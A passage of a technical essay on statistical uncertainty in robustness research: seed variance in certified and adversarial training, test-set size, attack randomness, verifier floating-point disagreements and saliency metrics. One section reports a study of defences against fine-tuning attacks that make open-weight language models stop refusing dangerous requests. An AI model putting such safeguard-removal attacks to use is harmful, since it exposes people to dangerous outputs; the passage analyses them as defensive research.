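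SABR is one of the 11 methods in Le and Cao's survey, which lists its largest gain as 7.26 points. In the table above, SABR beats IBP by 8.3 points, with a standard error of 0.41. That gap is about twenty standard errors, too large to come from seed variation. The three best methods are within 0.4 points of one another, so their order could easily be due to seed variation.

CROWN-IBP, also in the survey, had the largest gain, 9.85 points. It adds tighter bounds to IBP early in training. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), which introduced the method, explains that plain IBP's bounds are very loose when the weights are still random, so the training signal is almost useless at first and some runs never recover. It reports large differences between models and initializations for plain IBP. Le and Cao write that none of the 11 papers gives an estimate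 of uncertainty, but an appendix to this one reports the SDs over five runs of CROWN-IBP and describes them as very small.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, that paper reported certified accuracy of about 54% for its largest CROWN-IBP network and 45% for the corresponding IBP network. In *CTBENCH*, CROWN-IBP leads by only 1.4 points, just short of significance with three seeds each. The newer benchmark used a different architecture, a stronger verifier, later improvements to IBP and careful tuning of every method. IBP gained about ten points from these changes, far more than it would have gained from a new seed. Even an accurate error bar over seeds in the 2019 table would not have shown that IBP could improve this much.

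### Choosing the best seed

A certificate applies to one trained network and remains valid even if retraining with another seed gives different results. A company could train ten networks, verify them all and use the best.

Le and Cao anticipate this objection and give several replies. Picking a seed by its verification result amounts to tuning it on the test data. If changing only the seed produces a large gain, there is also little reason to believe that the network has learned the structure of the problem. Finally, the network that does best on one set of images may not do best on another. They found this on the Mars dataset but hardly at all on MNIST.

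The reply about tuning applies to the company's reported figure rather than its choice of network. If the company chooses the network on one set of images and verifies it on fresh ones, the new figure doesn't have this bias. A proof is just as valid for a network that has learned nothing sensible. The objection therefore seems right for a user of one particular network, and the spread across seeds is mainly a reason to verify that network instead of relying on the published result of another copy.

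A lucky seed does mislead when a paper proposes a training method, because the paper is then making a claim about future runs. After its main experiments, *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) repeated IBP training with ten seeds for two MNIST networks. The figures in its main table, 74% and 86.8%, were the best of the ten, because the paper had used that same seed to choose the training settings. For normally distributed results, the best of ten runs is on average about 1.5 SDs above the mean. The paper reports that an interval of two SDs around its IBP results would not have changed its conclusions, but that is more because the effects it studied were large than because tuning on one seed is sound.

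### Adversarial training that varies little, and training that collapses

Adversarial training can be as stable as certified training. In *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, Cho, Lee and Kim (2025) trained a network five times on a version of CIFAR-100 with many more images in some classes than in others. Under a 20-step PGD attack with ε = 8/255, the five runs reached accuracies of 22.42%, 22.23%, 22.27%, 22.12% and 22.52%, which they summarise as 22.31 ± 0.15. Accuracy on unaltered images varied more, with an SD of 0.27 points. Le and Cao found the opposite on MNIST, but they had fixed the accuracy in advance. Cho's team reported each run at the epoch where it did best against PGD, which may have narrowed the spread a little.

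The threshold mechanism explains part of the contrast with MNIST. Accuracy fell by 24 points between no attack and an attack at ε = 8/255. If the decline were linear, a 14% change in the safe radii would move robust accuracy by about 3.4 points, not 29. The observed SD was only 0.15 points, which corresponds to a change of about 0.6% in the radii. Training against attacks therefore seems to make the radii more consistent across seeds as well as flatten the curve.

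An SD of 0.15 points is small enough to detect fairly small differences between methods. The strongest competing method in the main table scored 21.85%, about 0.46 points below the new method's five-run average. Cho and colleagues repeated only their own method, but if the competitor's SD is the same, the SE of the difference between its single run and the five-run average is 0.15 × √(1 + 1/5) = 0.16 points. The lead is almost three times as large. On the rarest classes, the lead is so large that this calculation is hardly necessary. The new method averaged 17.84% with an SD of 0.11, while the same competitor scored 8.5%.

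Cho's team used a ten-step attack during training. With faster single-step methods, catastrophic overfitting can make the outcome depend on luck. *Efficient Robust Training via Backward Smoothing* (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 several times with single-step training from random starting points. The best run reached 46.30% robust accuracy, but the average was only 42.11% because many runs failed. The paper's comparison table lists the 46.30%. One failure in eleven would lower the average this far if failed runs ended at zero and every other run matched the best. Failures would have to be more frequent if the failed runs kept some of their robustness.

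The collapse occurs because a single FGSM step can miss strong attacks. FGSM moves from the original image as far as ε allows, in the direction given by the gradient of the loss at that image. This finds a strong attack only if the loss is close to linear within the allowed range. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* traces the failure to networks that become highly non-linear near the training images. The gradient at the image is then a poor guide to the worst perturbation nearby, and the network keeps training on attacks that are too weak to test it. The paper produced the same failure in a network with one convolutional layer and a few filters, so depth and size are not the cause.

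According to the same paper, random starting points don't prevent this as intended, and help mainly by making the average perturbation smaller. The paper proposes a penalty called GradAlign, which keeps the gradients at different points within the allowed range pointing in similar directions. *Fast is better than free* suggests the simpler precaution of running a PGD attack on a small batch of training images from time to time and stopping if accuracy suddenly drops. With steps larger than 11/255, training without this check ended at 0% robust accuracy, but stopping early preserved some robustness.

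### A ranking that the first seed reversed

The random seed can also change which of two defences looks better. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) studies language models whose weights anyone can download. An attacker can train such a model further on harmful examples until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Immunization alters the weights before release so that this training progresses slowly. The paper measures a defence by its harmful score, the percentage of the model's answers to 699 malicious questions that a separate classifier flags as harmful after the attack. A lower score is better.

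To save computation, they used a single seed in the main comparison between their method, BECON, and an earlier one, RepNoise. RepNoise did better in some configurations of the attack, and they later repeated two of these with three seeds. One trained the model for 20 epochs, and the other set the learning rate, which controls the size of the training steps, to 5 × 10⁻⁵.

| Attack | Defence | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean ± SD |
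|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 epochs | RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 ± 14.84 |
| 20 epochs | BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 ± 1.66 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 ± 20.06 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 ± 0.79 |

The main tables used the first seed, the only one of the three with which RepNoise scored lower. An error bar over the questions would not have shown that the result depended on the seed, because it leaves out the variation between training runs. With 699 questions, the standard error of the difference between 15.74% and 27.47% is about 2.2 points, so RepNoise appeared to be better by more than five standard errors.

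At 20 epochs, BECON leads by 6.8 points on average, but the standard error of that difference is 8.6 points because RepNoise varies so much, so the new runs do not prove that BECON is better. At the higher learning rate, RepNoise has the slightly lower mean, 32.68 against 33.43, but BECON has the lower score with two of the three seeds, by 13 and 9 points. A single very good run pulls the RepNoise mean down. Someone who must release one model and can't test several may care more about RepNoise's two bad runs than about its mean.

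The difference in stability has better support. The ratios of the two SDs are 9 and 25, both above the factor of six needed with three runs each. The pattern resembles the threshold effect in Le and Cao's data, with the attacker's effort in place of ε. With the first seed, RepNoise still worked at 20 epochs, but its score had risen to 43.35 by 50 epochs, close to what the second seed had reached at 20. The seed may mostly determine when the defence fails. BECON's score was also rising steeply around 20 epochs, from 3.43 at 10 epochs to 50.21 at 50, but at nearly the same point with every seed.

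The choice of configurations to repeat also matters. Nguyen and colleagues repeated two that RepNoise had won, and a method's best results are the most likely to be partly due to luck. They did not repeat the configurations at 50 epochs and at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, where RepNoise had also scored lower. They also did not repeat any configuration that BECON had won, where a new seed might have moved the result in the other direction.

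A larger effect is easier to establish with the same number of seeds. In another experiment, where the attacker mixes harmful examples into otherwise harmless training data, Nguyen's team tested a reduced version of BECON on the language model Qwen2-7B with three seeds and three sets of harmless data. The harmful scores were 7.29 ± 1.03, 7.10 ± 0.93 and 3.62 ± 1.47, compared with 33.86, 31.00 and 14.54 for a model without the defence. Each reduction is at least seven times the defended model's SD across seeds. The undefended scores have no reported SDs, but they would have to vary about as much as RepNoise's scores did to put the largest reduction in doubt.

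## The choice of test inputs and the randomness of the attack

Researchers who compare trained networks must also choose which images to test and how hard to attack each one. Both choices add uncertainty even without retraining.

### How many images to test

Each image counts as 0 or 1, so the SE of robust accuracy over n random images is √[p(1 − p)/n]. It is largest when the surviving share p is 50%:

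| Test images | SE (points) | 95% interval around 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 40% to 60% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 47% to 53% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 49% to 51% |

The MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets each have 10,000 images, so an SE of half a percentage point is possible in principle, but verifiers are often too slow to test that many. At five minutes per proof, the experiment by Le and Cao could have taken up to 31 days of computing time. With 10,000 images per network, the maximum would have been more than eight years.

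VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, caps the combined time limits for each set of problems at six hours, which is enough for 100 images at 3.6 minutes each. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) ran the verifier α,β-CROWN without this cap on six networks with certified training, using 10,000 test images per network and allowing 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier failed to reach a verdict on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems, and those failures alone add up to 35 days of computing.

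Images on which the verifier runs out of time can add more uncertainty than sampling error. Two of the six networks were trained on CIFAR-10 for ε = 2/255 and differ in width. For the narrower network, the verifier certified 66.04% of the images and ran out of time on 6.58%, so the true share of robust images is between 66.04% and 72.62%. For the wider network, it certified 60.28% and ran out of time on 14.33%, so the true share is between 60.28% and 74.61%. The wider network could be more robust even though its certified share is almost six points lower. Testing more images would not settle the question, since the standard error with 10,000 images is already only about 0.5 points.

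Attacks are much faster than proofs, but the strongest ones still take a long time on a full test set. A researcher can save time by attacking fewer images or by attacking all of them less thoroughly. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, used a weaker attack on all the images for one analysis, and their results differed from the full evaluation by less than 0.5 points on average. Cutting the test set to 1,000 images would have given a standard error of up to 1.6 points. The weaker attack seems to add less error, but it always overestimates robustness, and the overestimate may be larger for some models than for others.

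### Separating lasting differences from luck

A researcher who has trained ten networks may also want to know whether the network that did best on one sample of images would do best on another.

Le and Cao tested this by splitting their 100 images into the first 50 and the last 50 and correlating the ten networks' scores on the two halves. A network's score on each half can be treated as the sum of a lasting part, which would be the same on any images, and luck with those 50 images. In the additive model, the lasting part is the seed effect and the luck is the interaction averaged over the images. If luck on one half is unrelated to luck on the other, the correlation r between the halves equals the share of the variance in scores that comes from the lasting part.

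The full set of 100 images is more reliable than either half. To see by how much, set the variance of the scores on one half to 1, of which r is lasting and 1 − r is luck. Averaging the two halves leaves the lasting variance at r but reduces the luck to (1 − r)/2. The lasting share of the variance on all 100 images is then

reliability = r / [r + (1 − r)/2] = 2r/(1 + r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to estimate the reliability of a test from the correlation between its halves. Multiplying the observed SD by the square root of the reliability gives an estimate of the SD that would remain with unlimited images. For Le and Cao's networks, the results are:

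| Dataset | ε | Correlation of halves | Reliability of 100 images | Observed SD (points) | Lasting SD (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 0.989 | 0.99 | 22.3 | 22.2 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 0.986 | 0.99 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 0.966 | 0.98 | 20.5 | 20.3 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 0.834 | 0.91 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Mars | 0.0005 | 0.416 | 0.59 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 0.311 | 0.47 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
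| Mars | 0.0007 | 0.455 | 0.63 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| Mars | 0.0008 | 0.576 | 0.73 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 0.733 | 0.85 | 11.8 | 10.9 |

Almost all of the spread on MNIST would persist on new images, but on Mars at ε = 0.0006, about half of the variance is due to which images happened to be chosen. This matters when picking the best of several networks, because reliability is also the share of a network's lead that should remain on new images. A Mars network that scores 10 points above average at ε = 0.0006 should score only about 4.7 points above average on another 100 images. An MNIST network with the same lead at ε = 0.007 should keep 9.9 points of it.

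Ten networks are very few for estimating a correlation. The 95% interval around 0.311 is about −0.40 to 0.79, so the lasting SD in that row could be anywhere from zero to 5.5 points. Le and Cao highlight this correlation because it is the lowest of the six on Mars, but the lowest of six noisy estimates is probably too low. The average of the six is 0.55, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.71. The MNIST estimate of 0.986 is much more precise, with an interval of 0.94 to 0.997.

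A low correlation may only mean that 50 images are too few to detect modest differences between networks, not that robustness fails to carry over to new images. For a test k times as long as one half, the formula becomes kr/[1 + (k − 1)r]. With 1,000 Mars images, k is 20 and the reliability at ε = 0.0006 would rise from 0.47 to 0.90. Le and Cao expect more test data to reduce the variance between seeds only slightly. They are right about MNIST, but on Mars more images would remove a good part of that variance and make it easier to tell which network is best.

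### Why accuracy behaves differently

Accuracy without an attack gives almost the opposite result. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained the same small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with different seeds. After 64 epochs the networks averaged 94.42% accuracy with an SD of 0.149 points, and the best and worst were 1.4 points apart. Jordan then split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images each and scored every network on both. The quarter of the networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

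The reason is that the networks made nearly independent errors. One test image was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks and another by 60.7%. If success on one had nothing to do with success on the other, 21.97% of the networks would have got both right, and the observed figure was 21.83%. When errors are independent in this way, the variance of accuracy across seeds is

(1/n²) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

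where pᵢ is the share of networks that get image i wrong. This gives an SD of 0.145 points, almost the whole of the observed 0.149. It is smaller than the SE from sampling images, which is 0.23 points at this accuracy, because an image that every network gets wrong adds nothing to the differences between networks.

Subtracting the predicted variance from the observed variance and multiplying the difference by n/(n − 1) gives an unbiased estimate of the lasting variance. For these networks the lasting SD is 0.033 points, so the lasting variance is about a twentieth of the observed variance. The split-half method gives a similar result. Le and Cao cite a correlation of 3.1% from Jordan's experiment, which the Spearman–Brown formula converts to a reliability of 0.06. Jordan's method requires the result for each image in each run, but it uses more information than a single split and doesn't depend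 on which images land in which half.

Some accuracy differences are not due to luck. For networks trained for only four epochs, Jordan estimated a lasting SD of 0.52 points, compared with an observed SD of 0.56. When Jordan trained the larger version of the language model BERT further on a sentence-comparison task 1,000 times, the lasting SD was 2.08 points and the observed SD was 2.24. For the smaller version, they were 0.21 and 0.80. Lasting differences were also larger, for reasons Jordan does not know, when the test images came from a different source than the training images. For networks trained on the photographs of ImageNet, the lasting SD was 0.034 points on the usual test images and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object.

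Perturbed images also differ from the images an ordinary network learned from, which may partly explain why Le and Cao's differences on MNIST persist. The threshold effect may explain them more directly. If one network has slightly larger safe radii than another on most images, it will certify more images in any sample. The errors are then far from independent, and choosing new images doesn't average the difference away.

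Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured such distances directly. For each image, they searched for the smallest change that makes the network switch its answer, then for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and so on. They repeated this on MNIST with five seeds for each type of training. The distances varied less across seeds for one image than across images for one seed, so they used a single seed for each of their CIFAR-10 networks.

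This comparison of two plots, which doesn't report variances, is compatible with Le and Cao's results. If the typical safe radius varied only half as much across seeds as the radii vary across images, the share of images that are robust at the median radius would still have an SD of about 18 percentage points across seeds under the log-normal model. One seed may be enough to describe how far typical images are from the boundary, as Paiton and colleagues wanted to do, but it isn't enough to estimate the share of images beyond a fixed ε.

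### Where chance enters an attack

Two runs of the same attack on the same network and images can give different robust accuracies. PGD commonly starts from a random point within the allowed range. The model's loss usually has many local peaks, and the starting point affects which one PGD climbs. PGD may find an adversarial example from one starting point but, from another, get stuck at a peak where the network still classifies the image correctly.

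Some attacks involve chance at every step. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, introduced one that uses only the model's class scores and needs no gradients. Under the L∞ norm it works as follows:

1. It adds vertical stripes one pixel wide to the image, choosing at random whether each stripe raises or lowers each colour channel by ε.
2. It picks a square at a random position and chooses at random, for each colour channel, whether to set the change inside the square to +ε or −ε.
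3. It keeps the new square if the model comes closer to a mistake, and otherwise discards it.
4. It repeats the last two steps with smaller and smaller squares until the model misclassifies the image or the attack reaches its limit, for example 10,000 attempts.

By chance, one run may fool the model early, while another on the same image may use up all its attempts. The attack is still useful because it can succeed against models whose gradients mislead PGD.

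Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, because an attack can miss an adversarial example that exists but can't find one that doesn't. Randomness in the attack therefore causes error in only one direction, and averaging many runs doesn't cancel it as it would most measurement error.

### The mean over restarts and the worst case for each image

Suppose a researcher attacks each of five images four times, with a different random start each time. A result of 1 means the model still classifies the image correctly, and 0 means the attack succeeded.

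| | Start 1 | Start 2 | Start 3 | Start 4 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Image B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Image C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Image D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Image E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 20% |

An attacker who can try all four starts succeeds on every image except A, so the robust accuracy against that attacker is 20%. A paper could still correctly report 60 ± 0% over the four attack seeds, because each run on its own gives 60%. Reporting the worst of the four runs would also give 60%. To get the 20% figure, the researcher has to take the worst result for each image and then average over the images.

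The gap can be large in a realistic test set too. Suppose that out of 1,000 images, 500 always survive the attack, 300 never do, and each start has a 30% chance of success on each of the remaining 200. A single start gives an average robust accuracy of 64%, with an SD between attack seeds of only 0.6 points because random variation across the 200 images mostly cancels out. After ten starts, only about 6 of the 200 images still survive, and robust accuracy is 50.6%. The small SD correctly measures how repeatable a single-start attack is, but not how many vulnerable images it misses.

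The right figure depends on the attacker. Someone who has a copy of the model can try thousands of starts privately and use only the one that works, so the worst case is the relevant figure. The mean is appropriate for an attacker who gets a single attempt, and for damage that nobody chooses, such as blur or bad weather. Croce and colleagues average over types and severities of such corruptions but take the worst case for deliberate attacks. They repeat the criticism that an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, averaged robust accuracy over several attacks, although a real attacker would choose the most effective one.

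AutoAttack applies the worst-case rule to four attacks, run in this order: two versions of PGD, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and Square Attack. Each attack runs only on the images on which the earlier ones failed, so an image counts as robust only if all four fail. An unlucky start in one attack therefore matters less, because another attack may still succeed on the same image.

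The CIFAR-10 leaderboard in Croce and colleagues' paper suggests that the attack's randomness has little effect on the results for the top three models. The models' creators evaluated them with AutoAttack and one additional attack, and got 66.56%, 65.87% and 64.58%. The leaderboard's maintainers ran AutoAttack alone and got 66.58%, 65.88% and 64.64%. The differences are two, one and six images out of 10,000, even though they include the effect of the extra attack. The standard error from the choice of images is much larger, at almost half a percentage point.

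For other models, the choice of attack matters far more than its seed. Under AutoAttack, almost all models on the leaderboard had lower robust accuracy than their original papers reported. Four published defences had less than 10% robust accuracy, and two of them had less than 0.3%. An attack that works poorly against a particular defence can overestimate its robustness by nearly the same amount with every seed.

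### Defences that are random themselves

Some defences add randomness to the model, for example by adding noise to each image before classifying it. The same perturbed image may then fool the model on one attempt and fail on the next. RobustBench excludes such models, partly because robust accuracy no longer has the same meaning for them. If a model classifies a perturbed image correctly 90% of the time, an attacker who submits the image once has a 10% chance of fooling the model, but one who can submit it ten times has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of fooling it at least once.

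The randomness also makes the attacker's gradients noisy, so standard attacks do worse than they should. The usual remedy is to average the gradient over many random draws at each step, a method called Expectation over Transformation. Croce and colleagues note that even this may not be enough. A randomised defence can therefore look strong because noise weakens the attack, even though a better attack would succeed. They still see value in randomness, since it can improve robustness and is the basis of some certificates.

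### Verdicts that change with the computer

A verifier's proof should not depend on chance, but the calculations behind it can differ between computers. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of operations can affect the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that ONNX, the file format for networks in VNN-COMP, doesn't necessarily prescribe this order. The same network can therefore give different results on different software or hardware, whereas the competing verifiers are supposed to treat its calculations as exact real arithmetic.

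Verifiers offer counterexamples, which are perturbed inputs, as evidence that a network isn't robust. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the organisers checked these counterexamples, some fooled the network on one machine but not on another. The organisers scored the competition twice, once accepting only counterexamples that worked exactly on their own machine and once allowing a tolerance of one millionth.

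The verifier NNV scored 796 points under the strict rule but 697 with the tolerance, dropping it below its competitor nnenum, which scored about 740 under both. Accepting more counterexamples also means rejecting more proofs, because a proof that a network is robust is wrong if another verifier produces a valid counterexample. With the tolerance, NNV's recorded errors rose from 0 to 19. The penalty for each error is 150 points before scaling, as much as 15 correct answers earn, so a few borderline cases can outweigh many ordinary ones.

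In 2026 the organisers stopped applying a tolerance to the inputs. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance changes the problem, so that a proof of robustness and a counterexample could both be correct. The organisers now run each counterexample through a fixed version of the reference software. If it misses the required output by no more than 0.0001, the verifier that found it still gets full points, but the result doesn't count against a verifier that proved robustness. This makes the competition repeatable, but it doesn't settle which answer is right for inputs extremely close to the boundary, where different software may still disagree.

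Such disagreements are probably a minor source of error in a table of certified robustness. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Le and Cao used, solved 3,164 problems in the main part of the 2026 competition and had one incorrect result. Some errors may have gone unnoticed, since exposing a false proof requires a valid counterexample, but one error in about 3,000 is very small compared with an SD of 20 or 30 points between seeds. Computer speed probably matters more, because a faster computer can finish more proofs before the time limit. Le and Cao did not have the graphics card used in the competition, so they used a quarter of a newer one, which had similar computing speed.

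Small numerical differences can also change individual answers without changing the average. *JET* (2026) ran three language models on the same 570 questions and the same graphics card, changing only the software interface that performs the calculations. Between 12 and 16 answers changed for each model. Some went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so the changes often cancelled out in the overall accuracy and showed up only in a question-by-question comparison.

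## How saliency metrics are computed and where their scatter comes from

Robust accuracy can be computed from the model's predictions alone, but scoring a saliency map also requires choosing how to make the map, in what order to remove pixels, what to replace them with, and how to combine the model's outputs into one number. Each choice can change an image's score, even when the image and the network stay the same.

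### Removing pixels in order of importance

The deletion metric starts from the original image and replaces pixels one group at a time, beginning with those the map scores highest. After each step, the researcher records the probability the model gives to the class in question. If the map has found the pixels the model relies on, this probability should fall quickly. The score is the area under the curve (AUC) of probability against the share of pixels replaced, so a lower score is better. The insertion metric starts from a black or blurred image and restores the highest-scored pixels first. The probability should then rise quickly, so a higher AUC is better.

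The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) measures the average drop in probability instead:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], summed over k = 1, …, L

In this formula, f is the probability of the predicted class, x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k removals, and L is the number of removals. Tomsett and colleagues removed up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each CIFAR-10 image. A high AOPC is good when the most relevant pixels are removed first (MoRF), but a low one is good when the least relevant are removed first (LeRF), since removing unimportant pixels should have little effect on f.

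Faithfulness correlation removes one pixel at a time and restores it before removing the next:

Δᵢ = f(x) − f(x with pixel i replaced)

F = Pearson correlation between the saliency scores Rᵢ and the drops Δᵢ

It is 1 if the drops are exactly in line with the saliency scores and about 0 if the two are unrelated. For all three metrics, the figure in a results table is usually the mean over many images.

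### One map and two baseline values

None of these formulas specifies the baseline value, which replaces each removed pixel. In a hypothetical example, an image has five pixels with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a model outputs a weighted sum of the five values. The saliency map multiplies each pixel's brightness by its weight. The weights are also the model's gradients, so this map uses a common method called gradient × input.

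| Pixel | Brightness | Weight | Saliency | Drop if replaced with black (0) | Drop if replaced with grey (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.02 |

The model's output for the full image is 0.70. Removing the pixels in the map's order, from 1 to 5, gives these outputs:

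| Pixels removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Grey | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

To get the area under each curve, add the outputs, counting the first and last at half their value, and divide by the five steps. For black this is (0.35 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.11 + 0.03 + 0) / 5 = 0.218, and for grey it is 0.558. The other metrics change too:

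| Metric | Good score | Black | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion AUC | Low | 0.218 | 0.558 |
| AOPC, most relevant first | High | 0.460 | 0.135 |
| AOPC, least relevant first | Low | 0.240 | 0.065 |
| Faithfulness correlation | High | 1.00 | 0.66 |

The map is the same in both columns. It scores worse on three metrics and better on the fourth when pixels are replaced with grey, because grey changes the output less whichever pixel is replaced.

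Changing the baseline can also reverse which of two maps scores better. Suppose a second map ranks pixel 2 above pixel 1 and is otherwise the same as the first. Its deletion AUC is 0.238 with black, worse than the first map's 0.218, but 0.548 with grey, better than the first map's 0.558. Neither map is wrong, because the first ranks the pixels by how much they matter compared with black, and the second by how much they matter compared with grey.

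Tomsett and colleagues found such a reversal on real images. When they replaced the most relevant pixels first, gradient × input ranked highest with the dataset mean as the replacement, while SHAP, a method from game theory, ranked highest with random colours. The first result fits the five-pixel example. They had standardized the images, so the dataset mean was zero, which is also the value that gradient × input implicitly compares each pixel with.

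The baseline also determines how much information a removal destroys. If a map highlights the outline of an object, replacing those pixels with the mean colour leaves a line in the same place with a different contrast, and the network may still recognise the shape. Random colours break up the line, which helps to explain why Tomsett and colleagues got better MoRF scores for edge-like maps when they used random colours. Removing the least relevant pixels first favours edge-like maps because they give low scores to large areas of a single colour, and the mean colour can replace much of these areas without removing anything that identifies the object.

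### The model's confidence and the class

A probability can't fall below zero, so AOPC can't exceed f(x) × L/(L + 1). The maximum score for an image that the model classifies with a probability of 0.5 is therefore about half the maximum for one that it classifies with near certainty. The deletion metric, where lower scores are better, has the opposite bias, because its curve starts lower for an uncertain image and so tends to produce a lower score. Dividing each curve by its starting value would remove this effect of scale, but not every effect of confidence.

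High confidence can also make a saliency method score worse. Some methods, including SHAP and gradient × input, give negative scores to pixels that count against the predicted class. Removing these pixels first should raise the probability of that class, but it can barely rise if it is already above 0.99, as it was for 59% of the test images in the experiment by Tomsett and colleagues. Under LeRF, both methods did worse than random pixel removal on the full test set but better on the 1,600 images with a confidence of at most 0.8.

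Scores also vary with the class of the image. Frogs had better MoRF and faithfulness scores than the other classes, but worse LeRF scores. Tomsett and colleagues don't know why. A test set with more frogs would have had a different mean for every metric.

### Redundant pixels

Suppose a model outputs the higher brightness of two pixels, and both have a brightness of 0.9. Replacing one with black changes nothing because the other remains, but replacing both lowers the output from 0.9 to 0. Faithfulness correlation removes each pixel on its own, so it records no drop for either and gives a lower score to a map that highlights them. Deletion and AOPC detect the drop only at the second step, when both pixels are black.

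In *SAM*, a study of how sensitive saliency methods are to their settings, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) tested the Sliding Patch method, which covers parts of an image with a moving square and records how the network's classification probability changes. On a picture of a tennis ball 84 pixels wide, squares of 5, 17 and 29 pixels all produced blank maps because the network could still recognise the ball from the uncovered parts.

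In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) propose a standard form for documenting such problems and fill one out for deletion AUC. They list correlated features as a known cause of misleading results. Correlated features make the area too high, since the probability stays up while the redundant pixels remain, but the form describes the score as artificially low, which would be good under the usual convention. When comparing deletion scores from different papers, it helps to check whether each paper treats low or high scores as good.

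### Images the network has never seen

A photograph with a third of its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in an ordinary training set. The probability may fall because the important pixels are gone or because the image has become strange, and the deletion metric doesn't separate these two causes. Gipiškis and Kurasova point out that a saliency method could therefore score well by highlighting the pixels whose removal makes the image look most unnatural.

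Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, measured how irregular the curves are. If removing pixels only removed evidence for the class, the probability would never rise during deletion, but it fell or stayed level in only 65% of the steps. During insertion, it rose or stayed level in 67% of the steps when starting from a black image and 65% when starting from a blurred one. They suggest that the network may be mistaking black areas for objects, though a photograph can also contain details that count against the right class, and removing those should raise the probability.

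Their alternative avoids black pixels. They use FGSM to change every pixel by one brightness level out of 255, which lowers the probability but is invisible to people. They then undo the change pixel by pixel in the map's order. If the map is good, the probability should recover quickly. The probability moved in the expected direction in 97% of the steps. The new metric also ranked a map of random values last for all 15 combinations of dataset and network tested, while deletion did so for only two.

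This metric also has a built-in bias toward gradient maps. In a model that is a weighted sum, undoing the change at one pixel restores the probability in proportion to the size of that pixel's gradient, so a map of gradient sizes would get the best possible score, much as gradient × input did with black in the five-pixel example. Real networks are not weighted sums, but many behave almost like one over a change of one brightness level, so it is not very surprising that the metric ranked two gradient methods first and second on all three datasets. Images on which the attack fails are also a problem, because there is no drop to undo. FGSM succeeded on 95.8% of the chest X-rays, and Nieradzik and colleagues suggest leaving out the rest or switching to PGD, which succeeded on all the X-rays.

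### Random draws inside the metric

Computing some metrics involves random choices. Testing every pixel for faithfulness would have taken too long, so Tomsett and colleagues chose 100 pixel positions at random and used them for every image. A correlation calculated from 100 independent pairs has a standard error of about 0.1 when the true value is near zero, and the mean faithfulness of every method they tested was near zero. The choice of pixels alone could therefore account for an SD of roughly 0.1 between images, which could be reduced by testing more pixels per image but not by adding images.

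Random replacement colours add noise in the same way, and a researcher can reduce it by repeating the removal with new colours and averaging the results. SHAP methods often compare the input with a set of background examples, typically drawn from the training data. Using a different set changes the saliency map before the metric is applied.

### The explainer's own seed and settings

Two runs of a saliency method on the same network and image can also give different maps. LIME, for example, divides an image into patches of similar colour, greys out random sets of patches and estimates how much each patch matters from the changes in the model's output. A different seed selects different sets, which can change the estimates. Meaningful Perturbation searches for the smallest area that must be blurred to destroy the prediction, and the area it finds can depend on a random starting point. SmoothGrad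 averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, so the result depends on the number of copies.

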